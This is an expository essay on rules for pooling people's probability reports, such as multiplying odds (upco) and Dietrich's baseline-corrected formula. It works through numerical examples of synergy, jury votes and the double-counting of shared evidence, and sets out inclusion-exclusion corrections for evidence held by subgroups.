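Upco can give a probability outside the range of the individual reports, which Easwaran and colleagues call *synergy*. Their main example comes from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor works out the right dosage of a drug for a patient and is 97% confident in it, after allowing for her own fallibility. She asks an equally qualified colleague for an independent opinion, and he arrives at the same dosage with 96% confidence. Averaging the two would lower her confidence to 96.5%, even though he agrees with her and the dosage is wrong only if both doctors have made an unlikely mistake. Under upco, she multiplies her odds of 32.3 by his odds of 24 and gets odds of 776, or a probability of 99.87%.

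Two people who report the same probability can both have reason to raise it. Suppose two people watch a horse race and, before they talk, each is 80% sure that Horse A won. Each should become more confident on learning that the other agrees, and upco takes them to 94%. Any form of averaging leaves them at 80%, so the second person's observation adds nothing.

If a listener thinks her peer is more likely to report 80% for Horse A when it has won than when it has lost, then the report has a likelihood ratio above 1. By Bayes' rule, it must raise her probability that Horse A won, even if she was already at 80% or higher. If she leaves her probability unchanged, she is treating the report as no evidence.

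Lehrer and Wagner took the opposite view in 1983. They thought it obvious that combining opinions should preserve any consensus, so if two people both say x, the result should be x. This principle works for combining the opinions of people who have already shared their reasons, but it's a poor one for updating on a probability heard for the first time.

The choice between the two views depends on whether the report is still evidence once the listener takes account of everything she already knows. If the spectators stood at different points on the track, it probably is. If they watched the same blurred replay on the same screen, the blur may explain most of the peer's 80%, and the listener has already allowed for it. The general argument also establishes only the direction in which she should move. A listener at 80% who hears 80% should move up, but Bayes' rule can take her to 81% or to 99%,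 depending on how reliable she thinks the peer is. Upco's 94% requires the particular densities given above.

When peers disagree, upco often looks like averaging. If one says 30% and the other 70%, the odds multiply to 1 and both end up at 50%. Any rule that treats the two people alike, and treats the event and its negation alike, gives the same answer. Easwaran and colleagues think the popularity of such examples has misled philosophers into equating "give your peer equal weight" with "take the mean". Upco and the mean differ when the reports are not symmetric around 50%. At 40% and 90%, the mean is 65% and upco gives 86%, so the person at 40% moves nearly all the way to her peer, who hardly moves. Under upco, a peer who reports 50% does not change anyone else's probability.

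### The jury comparison

Upco fits a much older result about voting. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 concerns jurors who are each more likely to be right than wrong and who err independently. The majority verdict is then more reliable than any single juror. To connect this with probabilities, Easwaran and colleagues treat a juror of reliability p as a peer who reports p if he votes for the claim and 1 − p if he votes against it. If m jurors vote for it and n against, multiplying the odds gives

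pooled odds = (p / (1 − p))^(m − n)

When the jurors' odds are multiplied, only the difference between the votes for and against matters. With jurors who are 80% reliable, ten unanimous votes give odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. A vote of 1,010 to 1,000 gives the same odds. A linear pool gives 80% in the first case and 50.1% in the second.

Most people would find the unanimous ten more convincing. Easwaran and colleagues reply, correctly, that the two votes are equally strong evidence if the jurors are independent. But the intuition is reasonable, because the second vote would cast doubt on the assumptions about the jurors. If 2,010 independent jurors were each 80% reliable, we would expect about 1,600 of them to vote the same way. A near tie is more than thirty standard deviations from that, so a sensible observer would conclude that the jurors are much less reliable than 80% or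 that their errors aren't independent. Upco takes each report at face value, so it never discounts people's reports because of a pattern among them.

Like the logarithmic pool, upco is undefined if one person reports 0% and another reports 100%. If the reports are only very close to 0% and 100%, they cancel one for one, so six people who are almost certain something is true outweigh five who are almost certain it is false.

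### The order in which people meet

Under linear averaging, the person at 30% who met peers at 50% and 80% ended at a different probability depending on whom she met first. If she meets both at once and averages all three numbers, she gets a third answer, 53.3%.

With upco, she stays at 30% after meeting the peer at 50%, then moves to 63.2% after meeting the peer at 80%. In the other order, she moves to 63.2% first and stays there after meeting the peer at 50%. Multiplying all three odds at once, 3/7 × 1 × 4, also gives 12/7, or 63.2%.

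Cohen suggested in 2013 that a person should keep averaging over everybody she has met so far, which makes the order of the meetings irrelevant. But then she has to remember how many people have contributed to her opinion on each proposition, whereas under upco she only has to remember her current odds.

The timing of her own news doesn't matter either. If she alone learns something with a likelihood ratio of 4, it multiplies her odds by 4 whether she learns it before or after hearing from the others. But if every peer learns the same news before reporting, upco counts it once for each person. Upco also double-counts evidence when peers have already conferred with one another.

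### The uniqueness theorem

Order can matter in a less obvious way when a person's opinions on different subjects are connected. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, imagine a reader who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning and then reads a column that says 80%. Upco takes her to 73%, and splitting the difference takes her to 60%. Either way, she also has to revise whatever depends on the result, such as the chance that her party wins a majority. The natural method is Jeffrey conditioning, which leaves her probabilities *given* a win and *given* a loss alone and applies the new probability of a win to them:

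new P(H) = P(H | win) × new P(win) + P(H | loss) × new P(loss)

Pettigrew and Weisberg call the two steps together "Jeffrey pooling". If the columnist's opinion bears on other matters only through the candidate's prospects, Jeffrey pooling gives the same result as conditioning on the column, provided that the pooling step also agrees with conditioning.

The reader then turns to a second column, about a candidate for another seat. She has the same information at the end whichever column she reads first, so she should have the same opinions too. In their worked example, she starts with a 30% probability that both candidates win, 10% that only the first does, 20% that only the second does, and 40% that neither does. The first column gives the first candidate 80%, and the second column gives the second candidate 60%. The final probabilities, with averaging added for comparison, are these:

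| | First candidate wins | Second candidate wins |
|---|---|---|
| Upco, either order | 75.9% | 72.4% |
| Averaging, first column read first | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Averaging, second column read first | 61.0% | 62.7% |

Upco doesn't depend on the order of the columns because each column only multiplies the reader's probabilities by fixed numbers. Suppose the reader's four starting probabilities are in the proportions 3 : 1 : 2 : 4. The first column multiplies the first two numbers by 8 and the last two by 2. The second multiplies the first and third by 6 and the others by 4. Both orders give 18 : 4 : 3 : 4. Hartry Field essentially proved this in 1978 for a person who learns from sense experience. He proposed that each experience should multiply the odds of some proposition by a fixed number, and upco uses the columnist's odds as that number.

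The new theorem says that only upco works. Pettigrew and Weisberg assume that the rule for combining two probabilities meets five conditions:

- The result depends on the two probabilities and on nothing else.
- Swapping the two people makes no difference.
- If one person is at 50%, the result rises when the other person's probability rises.
- The result never jumps because of a tiny change in a report.
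- If both people are at 50%, the result is 50%.

Under these conditions, upco is the only rule that makes the order irrelevant for every pair of columns and every reader who gives nonzero probability to all four combinations of results.

The proof relies on Wagner's 2002 theorem that, for such a reader, two Jeffrey updates give the same result in either order only if each multiplies the odds of its own proposition by the same factor whether it comes first or second. Suppose that the reader gives both candidates 50% and is all but certain that they will win or lose together, so that a column about one shifts her opinion of the other almost equally. If a column gives the first candidate 50%, then by the last condition she stays at 50%, so the column's factor is 1. By Wagner's theorem, its factor must also be 1 if she reads it after another column has moved her away from 50%. With the other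 conditions, this implies that a report of 50% never changes anyone's opinion. Now suppose that the column gives 80%. If she reads it first, it takes her from 50% to 80% and so multiplies her odds by 4. It must therefore multiply her odds by 4 whatever she has read before, which is the rule upco prescribes.

Pettigrew and Weisberg don't claim that upco is always the best rule. They regard symmetry as perhaps the most restrictive condition, since one party is often better informed than the other. Order can also matter for good reason, as when a pundit gives a serious opinion if consulted first but sulks and gives a wild one if consulted second. Without symmetry, other rules also make the order irrelevant, such as never changing one's mind.

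The condition that two reports of 50% combine to 50% deserves more suspicion than symmetry does. Pettigrew and Weisberg defend it on the ground that if neither person has an opinion, combining them shouldn't produce one. This equates a report of 50% with having no opinion, but an expert who says 50% about an event that she would have put at 2% before looking into it has a strong opinion. If this condition and the third one both used 2% instead of 50%, the same proof would lead to a multiplicative rule under which a report of 2% changes nothing. So the theorem gives a good reason to multiply, but it assumes the figure of 50%.

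### Three low reports

For the experts who say 10%, 10% and 20%, upco multiplies odds of 1/9, 1/9 and 1/4 to get 1/324, a probability of 0.3%. This is lower than any of the reports, and lower than the 2% that all three would have said before seeing any evidence.

The reason is that upco's *break-even point*, the report it treats as no evidence either way, is 50%. Any lower report counts as evidence against the event, so a report of 10% enters the calculation as a likelihood ratio of 1/9, and a report of 20% as a ratio of 1/4. But each expert found evidence *for* the event, with ratios of 5.4, 5.4 and 12.3. More experts would make the error worse, because each new one who says 10% divides the odds by another nine. A decision maker who starts at 2% herself and applies upco as a fourth peer ends up at 0.006%.

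Upco fits this case badly because of the densities behind it. In the simplest version, a peer's report of q has density 2q if the event occurs and 2(1 − q) if it doesn't. A listener who holds this view of her peers and thinks the event has a 2% probability must expect a peer's report to average 34%, so she would find a report of 10% surprisingly low. But anyone who knew that well-informed people start from 2% would expect an average far below 34%.

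Upco's answer of 0.3% would be correct for the same three numbers if the experts had all started from 50% and each had found separate evidence against the event. Each expert's reported odds would then equal the likelihood ratio of their evidence, as upco assumes.

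## Dividing out the starting probability

Upco erred for the three experts because it measured their reports against 50%. Measured against the 2% they started from, the reports correspond to likelihood ratios of 5.4, 5.4 and 12.25. If the experts' evidence is conditionally independent, the ratios multiply to 363. Multiplying the starting odds of 1/49 by 363 gives odds of 7.4, or a probability of 88%.

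This is more than four times the highest report, even though every expert still thinks the event unlikely. An event with starting odds of 1/49 reaches even odds when the evidence for it has a likelihood ratio of 49. One expert who says 10% and another who says 20% have a combined ratio of 67, so their reports alone would raise the probability to 58%.

### The derivation

Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, derives the general rule (the journal version came out in 2010). In the simplest case, the members of a group all give each possibility x the same starting probability p(x). Member i then learns some private evidence Eᵢ, updates by Bayes' rule and reports Pᵢ(x). The group should end up where a single person would if she started from p and learned everything:

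group P(x) = P(x | E₁, …, Eₙ)

By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to

p(x) × P(E₁, …, Eₙ | x)

and if the members' evidence is conditionally independent, that equals

p(x) × P(E₁ | x) × … × P(Eₙ | x)

It looks as if someone would have to collect all the evidence to work this out. But each member has already applied Bayes' rule to her own evidence, so

Pᵢ(x) = p(x) × P(Eᵢ | x) / P(Eᵢ)

which rearranges to

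P(Eᵢ | x) = P(Eᵢ) × Pᵢ(x) / p(x)

The factor P(Eᵢ) is the same for every x, so it disappears in the final rescaling. Substituting the rest gives

group P(x) = c × P₁(x) × … × Pₙ(x) / p(x)^(n − 1)

The exponent is n − 1 because each of the n reports includes the starting probability once, and the group should count it only once. On a yes-or-no question, the group's odds are the product of everyone's odds divided by the starting odds raised to the power n − 1. For the three experts, that is 49²/324, or about 7.4, as before.

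Multiplying the experts' likelihood ratios doesn't require choosing weights. A well-informed expert still usually has more influence, because strong evidence has moved her report further from the starting probability.

If the members also have some evidence in common, p(x) must be the probability they would all give on that evidence alone, their *shared baseline*. The three experts have no evidence in common, so their baseline is the 2% they started from.

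### Why nobody has to disclose the evidence

The final formula uses only the reports and the starting probability, not the details of the evidence. A move from 2% to 10% implies the same likelihood ratio whether the expert saw a satellite photograph or talked to a colleague, and the group needs only that ratio for this question.

Dividing out the starting probability is useful when people can't describe what they know. Dietrich imagines a juror who notices a suspicious smile on the defendant's face, while the other jurors don't know what a suspicious smile would look like. She may not be able to explain it to them in a reasonable time. She only has to say how probable she thinks guilt is now, and how probable she thought it was before she saw the smile.

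The drawback is that the group has to accept her own reading of her evidence. Dietrich explicitly assumes that the group assigns her evidence the same probability under each hypothesis as she does. He defends this on the grounds that the others can't judge evidence they haven't seen, and that even if she tried to describe it, they would be judging an approximation.

Multiplying likelihood ratios also multiplies their errors. Suppose each of the three experts overreacts and reports a likelihood ratio twice as large as her evidence deserves. The group's odds are then eight times too high, and the group arrives at 88% when the correct answer is 48%. The same mistakes make the logarithmic pool's odds only twice too high, since it averages them. Anyone who knows that her experts tend to overreact should shrink their likelihood ratios before multiplying.

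### How much depends on the 2%

Here is the group's probability for the same three reports under different starting probabilities.

| Starting probability | Implied likelihood ratios | Group's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11, 11, 24.75 | 96.8% |
| 2% | 5.4, 5.4, 12.25 | 88.1% |
| 5% | 2.1, 2.1, 4.75 | 52.7% |
| 10% | 1, 1, 2.25 | 20% |
| 50% | 1/9, 1/9, 1/4 | 0.3% |

The pooled probability falls as the starting probability rises. Dietrich asks how more initial support for a hypothesis could make it less probable. This happens because the experts' reports stay fixed, so a higher starting probability means that they found less evidence for the event, or found evidence against it. If they started from 10%, the two who still say 10% found no evidence either way, and the group should adopt the other expert's 20%.

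The group's probability is just as sensitive to the starting probability when everyone agrees. In Dietrich's figures, if two people both say 75%, the group's probability is 98.8% if they started from 10%, and 50% if they started from 90%.

The problem gets worse in larger groups because the exponent grows with the number of experts. Lowering the starting probability from 2% to 1% multiplies the group's odds by about 4 with three experts and by about 560 with ten.

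The 88% therefore depends on the 2% starting probability being accurate. A decision maker who knows only that the experts started between 1% and 5% can conclude that the answer lies between 53% and 97%. That range is wide, but all of it is far above anything she could get by averaging.

### Individualwise Bayesianity

We may prefer to judge a pooling rule by its general behaviour, without assuming anything about how the reports came about. For groups whose members hold private evidence, Dietrich and List propose a requirement called *individualwise Bayesianity*, which says that the result should be the same whether one member learns something before the group pools its opinions or the group pools first and then updates on the same information. The argument for it is the same as for external Bayesianity, that people could otherwise exploit the timing of news.

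Suppose the expert at 20% learns something with a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises her probability to 50%. When the experts pool again by Dietrich's formula, the group's odds rise from 7.4 to 29.6, a probability of 96.7%. Updating the group's 88% directly gives the same result. The logarithmic pool rises only from 12.7% to 18.8%, whereas updating 12.7% on the same evidence would give 36.8%.

Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative rules satisfy the requirement. To see why, suppose three experts answer a yes-or-no question, and let k be the odds the rule gives the group when all three say 50%. Now one expert moves to 10%. She could have got there by learning something with a likelihood ratio of 1/9, so the group's odds must become k/9. They become k/81 when another expert moves to 10%, and k/324 when the last one moves to 20%. The experts can reach any set of reports from 50% in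 this way, so the rule must multiply everyone's odds together and then multiply by k.

The same steps work for more than two possibilities, starting from an opinion that makes them all equally probable. The proof requires no technical conditions, and unlike the uniqueness theorems for logarithmic pooling, it covers a single yes-or-no question.

But the requirement doesn't determine k. Upco, which has k = 1, satisfies individualwise Bayesianity as well as any other multiplicative rule does. In the general case, a fixed probability function P₀(x) takes the place of k. Dietrich and List call it the *calibrating function*, and they find it by considering a group whose members have no private evidence. All of them then report p, so the group should report p too. Since the rule gives something proportional to P₀(x) × p(x)ⁿ, P₀(x) must be proportional to 1/p(x)^(n − 1), which is the factor in Dietrich's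 formula.

For three experts who start from 2%, k is 49², or 2,401, which cancels the two surplus copies of the starting odds. Odds of 2,401 to 1 correspond to a probability of 99.96%, but k is a correction, not anyone's opinion of how likely the event is.

Dietrich and List derive upco by adding the condition that if all members consider every possibility equally probable, the group must too. They find this plausible only if the members have no background information in common. Even then, it relies on the principle of insufficient reason, under which possibilities are treated as equally probable when nothing favours any of them. The condition plays the same role as Pettigrew and Weisberg's assumption that two reports of 50% combine to 50%, and it is just as unsuitable for people who start from 2%.

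### News for one member and news for everyone

A group might reasonably want a rule that satisfies both individualwise Bayesianity and external Bayesianity, its counterpart for news that everyone receives. In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich proves that no rule can satisfy both if it uses only the members' current opinions.

Suppose all three experts learn the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4. External Bayesianity requires the group's odds to rise by a factor of 4. But the experts could also update one at a time, and individualwise Bayesianity requires each update to multiply the group's odds by 4, for a total factor of 64. The final reports are the same either way, so no pooling rule can satisfy both conditions unless the evidence is uninformative.

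Dietrich classifies the requirements by who learns the news, and by whether the news rules out some of the group's possibilities or only makes some more probable than others. He assumes that there are more than two possibilities and that the members haven't jointly ruled all of them out. With the two mild axioms from the earlier discussion of his paper, the only rules left raise each member's probabilities to the power of a weight, multiply them and rescale. The weights depend on the kind of news:

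| Who learns the news | News that rules possibilities out | News that changes how probable they are |
|---|---|---|
| Every member | At least one weight above zero | Weights sum to one |
| One member | All weights above zero | All weights equal one |
| Any number of members | All weights above zero | No rule works |

A group can handle news that rules possibilities out however many members receive it, because ruling something out twice has the same effect as ruling it out once. (The rule with all weights equal to one is upco. One of the mild axioms is the condition about equally probable possibilities, and without it the calibrating function comes back.)

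It is often unclear which row of the table applies. Dietrich points out that two people who both see a car arrive see it from slightly different angles, so strictly speaking they almost never learn the same thing. But their evidence still isn't independent, so the second person's view adds little to the first's.

He thinks the impossibility arises because the group's list of possibilities is too short. If a list of weather outcomes also distinguished cases in which the radio forecasts rain from cases in which it doesn't, a forecast would rule out possibilities and the problem would disappear. This is right in principle, but the experts would then have to report a probability for every combination of the event and the evidence any of them might come across, and the simple formula was meant to avoid that work.

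Dietrich's earlier formula is a more practical solution because it uses the shared baseline as well as the reports. If all three experts learn the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4, their reports rise to 30.8%, 30.8% and 50%, and their shared baseline rises from 2% to 7.5%. Dividing out the new baseline gives odds of 29.6 to 1 (96.7%), four times the old odds, which is the correct update. Someone who forgot to change the baseline would count the evidence three times and get 99.8%.

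### When the experts start from different probabilities

The derivation still works if each expert has her own starting probability pᵢ(x). One divides each report by the starting probability of the person who made it, which isolates the effect of her evidence, and then applies all the evidence to a starting probability p(x) for the group:

group P(x) = c × p(x) × [P₁(x) / p₁(x)] × … × [Pₙ(x) / pₙ(x)]

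Suppose the experts who say 10%, 10% and 20% started from 1%, 2% and 5% respectively. Their likelihood ratios are 11, 5.4 and 4.75, so the expert who reports the highest probability now has the weakest evidence. The product of the three ratios is 284.

The group's conclusion should depend on its own starting probability. If it starts at 1% it reaches 74%, and if it starts at 5% it reaches 94%. A higher starting probability raises the answer here because the strength of the evidence is already fixed, whereas in the earlier table it lowered the answer.

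A decision maker who is revising her own opinion can simply use her own starting probability. A group that wants a common opinion has to find a starting probability, and Dietrich discusses three ways to do so.

The group could treat all possibilities as equally probable. On a yes-or-no question that means starting from 50%, which would take the group to 99.6%. Dietrich also suggests leaving out p(x) as an approximation when the combined evidence is strong, which has the same effect. This makes little difference if the starting probability would have been near 50%, but it works badly for rare events. In the original example, where everyone started from 2%, it would raise the result from 88% to 99.7%.

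The group could also appoint somebody to choose the figure. Dietrich admits that this is somewhat arbitrary and undemocratic.

Or the group could pool the starting probabilities, which seems the best of the three options. This is easier than pooling the members' final probabilities, because the starting probabilities all rest on the same shared information, so averaging them doesn't waste anyone's private evidence. If everyone starts from 2%, the group can safely start from 2% as well. Equal weights are also easier to justify, because no member is better informed than another, although some may be better at interpreting what they all know.

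These are the conditions under which external Bayesianity makes sense, so Dietrich recommends the logarithmic pool for this step. He proves that his formula then handles news correctly whether one member receives it or all of them do, and that it fails in both cases if the method of pooling the starting probabilities isn't externally Bayesian. In the example, the logarithmic pool of 1%, 2% and 5% is 2.2%, and the group ends at 86%. The arithmetic mean is 2.7%, which leads to 89%. The choice between these two averages matters much less than the choice between averaging and multiplying did for the reports.

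Dietrich discusses a view he attributes to the economist John Harsanyi, that rational people disagree only because they have different information. If so, the expert who started from 5% had already seen something that the one who started from 1% had not. Dividing out her 5% would throw that evidence away, and we should instead go back to a probability that the two experts shared. Dietrich rejects this view because he thinks people can disagree even when they have the same information. He adds that even if Harsanyi were right, nobody remembers the opinion they held before their first experiences.

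Philosophers dispute a closely related idea, the uniqueness thesis, according to which a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards a given claim. Elkin and Pettigrew, who don't take sides, trace the thesis to Richard Feldman and contrast it with L. J. Savage's 1954 remark that reasonable people with the same evidence may have different degrees of confidence. If Feldman is right, at least two of three different starting probabilities are mistaken, and averaging them reduces error. If Savage is right, all three may be reasonable and the average is a compromise. The group can average in either case, provided that the starting probabilities rest on the same information. But an expert who has worked on a question for ten years may not be able to say what she would have thought without that work, and some of what she learned will probably affect the starting probability she gives.

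## How shared evidence is counted more than once

Dietrich's formula combines reports of 10%, 10% and 20% into 88% on the assumption that each expert learned something the others did not know. But experts on the same subject have usually read many of the same things, and the formula then counts the evidence they share once for every expert.

Suppose that n people start from odds O. All of them use one piece of evidence with likelihood ratio L, and person i also has private evidence with ratio aᵢ. If all these pieces are conditionally independent, person i reports odds of

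O × L × aᵢ

and the product of everybody's odds is

Oⁿ × Lⁿ × a₁ × … × aₙ

Someone who knew everything would have odds of O × L × a₁ × … × aₙ. Dividing the product by the starting odds n − 1 times leaves one O, as it should, but it also leaves n copies of L. The result is too high by a factor of L to the power n − 1. If the shared evidence has a ratio of 5, that makes the odds 25 times too high with three people and almost two million times too high with ten. (Shared evidence *against* the event makes them too low in the same way.)

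Engineers have the same problem with prior probabilities when they combine estimates from several sensors. *Bayesian data fusion with shared priors* (2022) warns that a system may count its prior several times if it simply multiplies the separate units' estimates.

### Three orders of learning and pooling

Easwaran and colleagues locate the mistake by comparing three orders in which a person, P, might learn a piece of evidence E and hear her peers' probabilities:

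1. P hears her peers' probabilities and applies upco. Then she learns E.
2. P learns E. Then she hears from her peers, who have not learned it.
3. P and all her peers learn E. Then she hears their revised probabilities.

Suppose P and two others all say 50%, and evidence E has a likelihood ratio of 4. If P hears the others' reports before learning E, she stays at 50%, and E then takes her to 80%. If only she learns E and then hears their reports, she goes to 80% and stays there. But if all three learn E, they all say 80%, and P multiplies 4 × 4 × 4 to get odds of 64 to 1, or 98.5%. The right answer is still 80%, because all three are using the same evidence.

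Easwaran and colleagues prove that this holds in general, for evidence that makes some possibilities more probable without simply ruling others out. The first two orders agree if P's view of how probable E is under each answer doesn't change when she hears her peers' opinions about the question. In the third order, if all n people agree on the strength of the evidence, the surplus factor is again L to the power n − 1.

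The error can occur even when the peers disagree. If one of P's two peers assigns E a likelihood ratio of 2 and the other assigns it 8, the surplus factor is 16, the same as when both assign it 4.

### Dividing by the shared baseline

The remedy is to divide by the odds of the shared baseline, which are O × L, instead of the starting odds:

pooled odds = odds₁ × … × oddsₙ / (baseline odds)ⁿ⁻¹

This removes the surplus copies of O and L together and leaves one of each.

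Easwaran and colleagues illustrate the correction with three friends in Southern California who want to know whether Saturday will be sunny. They all know that about 80% of days there are sunny. The baseline odds are 4, so P should divide the product of the three friends' odds by 4², or 16. If all three say 80%, nobody has learned anything about this Saturday, and the formula gives 80%. Upco gives 98.5% because it counts the shared base rate three times.

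Suppose instead that P has looked nothing up and says 80%, while Q and R have consulted different sources and say 90% and 70%. The pooled odds are (4 × 9 × 7/3) / 16 = 5.25, a probability of 84%. R's 70% counts as evidence against sunshine because it is lower than the 80% R would have said without special information.

Dividing by 16 has the same effect as adding two imaginary friends who each say 20%. Easwaran and colleagues also use this device for biased peers. If P thinks that a fan of the Los Angeles Clippers would give the team a 60% chance of winning even without any evidence, she can cancel his optimism by adding an imaginary peer who says 40%. The arithmetic is the same, but P wants to remove the fan's bias entirely, whereas the friends' 80% reflects good evidence that she should count once. Her own report already includes that evidence, so she cancels only the copies in the other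 two.

The formula is easiest to apply when people first share what they know and agree on a probability, then collect evidence separately. The agreed probability is the baseline. Otherwise, they have to work out what they would have thought on the common evidence alone, which is much harder.

Sometimes one person has all of another's evidence and more. Suppose P and Q agree on 70%, and then Q alone investigates further and moves to 80%. All of P's evidence is shared, so the baseline is her own 70%. Her odds cancel in the formula, and she should adopt Q's 80%. Upco would take her to 90%, because it counts their shared evidence twice. If two people investigate separately and both come back with 80%, P should go to 87%, since each has found their own reason to move up from 70%.

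### One argument that all three experts have used

Suppose the experts who say 10%, 10% and 20% have all read the same argument that the event is likely, and that the rest of their evidence is private.

If the argument has a likelihood ratio of 5, it raises the baseline from 2% to 9.3%. The two experts who say 10% then each have very weak private evidence, with a ratio of 1.09, while the expert who says 20% has private evidence with a ratio of 2.45. Multiplying the three ratios gives 2.9, which raises the probability from 9.3% to a pooled 23%.

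If the argument has a likelihood ratio of 10, the baseline is 16.9%, and the two experts who say 10% must have found private evidence against the event, with a ratio of 0.54 each. The third expert found weak evidence for it, with a ratio of 1.2. The pooled probability is 6.9%, lower than any of the reports, because the first two experts each have evidence that the other lacks. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would go below 10%, and the third expert's evidence is too weak to bring the probability back up to that level.

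| Likelihood ratio of the shared argument | Shared baseline | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing shared) | 2% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 64.9% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 22.9% |
| 7.1 | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 16.9% | 6.9% |

At a ratio of 7.1, the answer is the same as the logarithmic pool's, because the baseline then equals the average of the experts' log odds and their private evidence cancels out.

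Every row of the table has the same reports and the same starting probability. The pooled odds are 7.4 divided by the square of the argument's ratio. That ratio could be any positive number, so any probability strictly between 0% and 100% could be the right answer. No formula that uses only the three reports and the 2% can be right in all of these cases. Someone has to supply the baseline or an equivalent judgment.

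The pooled probability falls from 88% to below 50% if the shared argument has a likelihood ratio above 2.7, a ratio that would move a person who started at 2% to only 5.3%. I expect most panels of specialists to share at least that much evidence.

### Evidence that only some of the experts share

With two people, every piece of evidence is either private to one or shared by both, so the baseline correction is enough. They multiply their odds and divide once by the odds based on the evidence they share. *Factor Graphs for Heterogeneous Bayesian Decentralized Data Fusion* (2021) gives the same rule for two machines tracking the same object, which multiply their probability distributions and divide by the distribution based on their common information.

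Three people can also have evidence that two of them share and the third lacks. Write a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the likelihood ratios of the private evidence, b₁₂, b₁₃ and b₂₃ for the evidence that exactly two people have, and c for the evidence that all three have. If all these pieces are conditionally independent, the first person's odds are

odds₁ = O × a₁ × b₁₂ × b₁₃ × c

and the others' odds have the same form. The product of all three is

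O³ × a₁a₂a₃ × (b₁₂b₁₃b₂₃)² × c³

Private evidence appears once, as it should, but evidence that two people share appears twice, and evidence that all three share appears three times.

Now let S₁₂ be the odds that the first two people would hold on everything they have in common, whether or not the third person also has it. This is O × b₁₂ × c. Define S₁₃ and S₂₃ in the same way. Dividing the product by S₁₂, S₁₃ and S₂₃ removes the extra copy of each b, but it also removes every copy of O and c. Multiplying by S₁₂₃ = O × c, the odds on what all three share, puts one copy of each back:

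pooled odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × odds₃ × S₁₂₃ / (S₁₂ × S₁₃ × S₂₃)

This is the inclusion-exclusion principle. To count the people who belong to at least one of three clubs, one adds the three membership totals, subtracts the number of people in each pair of clubs, and adds back the number in all three. For larger groups, one likewise divides by the odds for every subset with an even number of people and multiplies by the odds for every subset with an odd number.

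If only two of the three experts have read the argument with a ratio of 5, the formula divides 7.4 by 5 instead of 25, and the pooled probability is 60%. It doesn't matter which two have read it.

Overlaps between pairs of experts are easy to miss, because asking a panel what they *all* know would not reveal them. Suppose there are three arguments, each with a ratio of 2, and a different pair of experts has read each one. Nothing is common to all three experts, so their shared baseline is still 2%, and dividing by it gives odds of 7.4, or 88%. But this counts each argument twice, so the correct odds are 7.4 divided by 8, or 48%.

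### Dietrich's general formula

Dietrich uses the term *subgroup information* for evidence held by more than one member but not by all. He proves that if the items of evidence are conditionally independent, the members' total bodies of evidence are conditionally independent exactly when there is no subgroup information. When a subgroup shares such information, its members' evidence is positively correlated under at least one of the hypotheses, and the simple formula fails.

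His example is a jury of three who have all read the charge. Juror 1 has also heard the first witness and noticed that the defendant was nervous. Juror 2 has heard the second witness and noticed the defendant smiling. Juror 3 has heard both witnesses and talked privately with the defendant.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the charge alone supports a 20% probability of guilt, or odds of 1/4. The likelihood ratios are 3 for the first witness's report, 2 for the second's, 2 each for the nervousness and the smiles, and 2/3 for the chat. The jurors then report odds of 3/2, 1 and 1, or probabilities of 60%, 50% and 50%. A person with all the evidence would have odds of 4, or 80%.

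Dietrich reaches this figure by applying the two-person rule several times:

- Jurors 1 and 3 share the charge and the first witness, which support odds of 3/4. Jurors 2 and 3 share the charge and the second witness, which support odds of 1/2. These two opinions have only the charge in common, so they combine to 3/4 × 1/2 ÷ 1/4 = 3/2. That is the opinion of someone who has read the charge and heard both witnesses.
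- Jurors 1 and 2 share only the charge, so their own opinions combine to 3/2 × 1 ÷ 1/4 = 6.
- Juror 3 shares the charge and both witnesses with the other two taken together. Adding his opinion therefore gives 6 × 1 ÷ 3/2 = 4.

The inclusion-exclusion formula gives the same result. Jurors 1 and 2 share no evidence beyond what all three share, so S₁₂ and S₁₂₃ cancel, leaving (3/2 × 1 × 1) / (3/4 × 1/2) = 4. Dividing only by the baseline that all three jurors share would give odds of 24, or a probability of 96%.

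Dietrich's procedure and the inclusion-exclusion formula always agree, because both count each item of evidence once, but the formula takes much less work. Dietrich calculates that for n people his procedure can involve 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 intermediate opinions, which is more than two billion for five people. The formula needs at most 2ⁿ − 1, or 31 for five people.

The harder task is getting those opinions. Every subgroup with evidence of its own would have to meet, find out what evidence its members share, and agree on a probability given that evidence alone. A panel of ten has 1,023 subgroups, counting individuals and the whole panel. Dietrich thinks the task is manageable if only a few subgroups matter. On a climate panel, for example, the physicists might share one body of evidence, the biologists another, and the meteorologists a third. The panel would then need one opinion from each expert,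 one from each discipline, and one from the whole panel.

If nobody belongs to two disciplines, the calculation has two stages. The first pools the experts in each discipline using that discipline's baseline, and the second pools the three results using the whole panel's baseline. Suppose each discipline has four experts and all twelve say 10%. The panel's baseline is 2%, and the evidence shared within each discipline would raise it to 8%. Each discipline then pools to 19%, and the panel to 97%. Pooling all twelve experts directly with the 2% baseline would give odds of about 14 million to one.

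A group can also remove subgroup information by sharing it with everyone. If the jurors tell one another what both witnesses said, the shared baseline rises to 60%, jurors 1 and 2 move to 75%, and juror 3 stays at 50%. The simple formula then gives 3 × 3 × 1 divided by (3/2)², which is 4 again. This seems the better method whenever people can describe the evidence, because it requires one hypothetical opinion instead of several.

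Neither method deals with evidence that is related but not identical. For example, two pollsters who use the same faulty sampling method have different data, so a list of shared evidence would not include their polls, but the polls will tend to be wrong in the same way. Dietrich also assumes that people who share a piece of evidence agree on how strong it is.

### Opinions that already contain other opinions

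People can also come to share evidence by telling each other their probabilities. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, P gives a claim 80%, and Q and R each give it 60%. If their evidence is independent and P hears both of their probabilities, her odds become 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, which is a probability of 90%.

Suppose that Q and R meet first. Each applies upco and moves to odds of 2.25, or 69%. If P then meets only Q, she multiplies 4 by 2.25 and reaches the correct 90%, because Q's new opinion already includes R's. But if she meets both Q and R, she multiplies 4 by 2.25 twice and reaches 95%. She has counted each of their original opinions twice, as if she had met four people who each said 60%.

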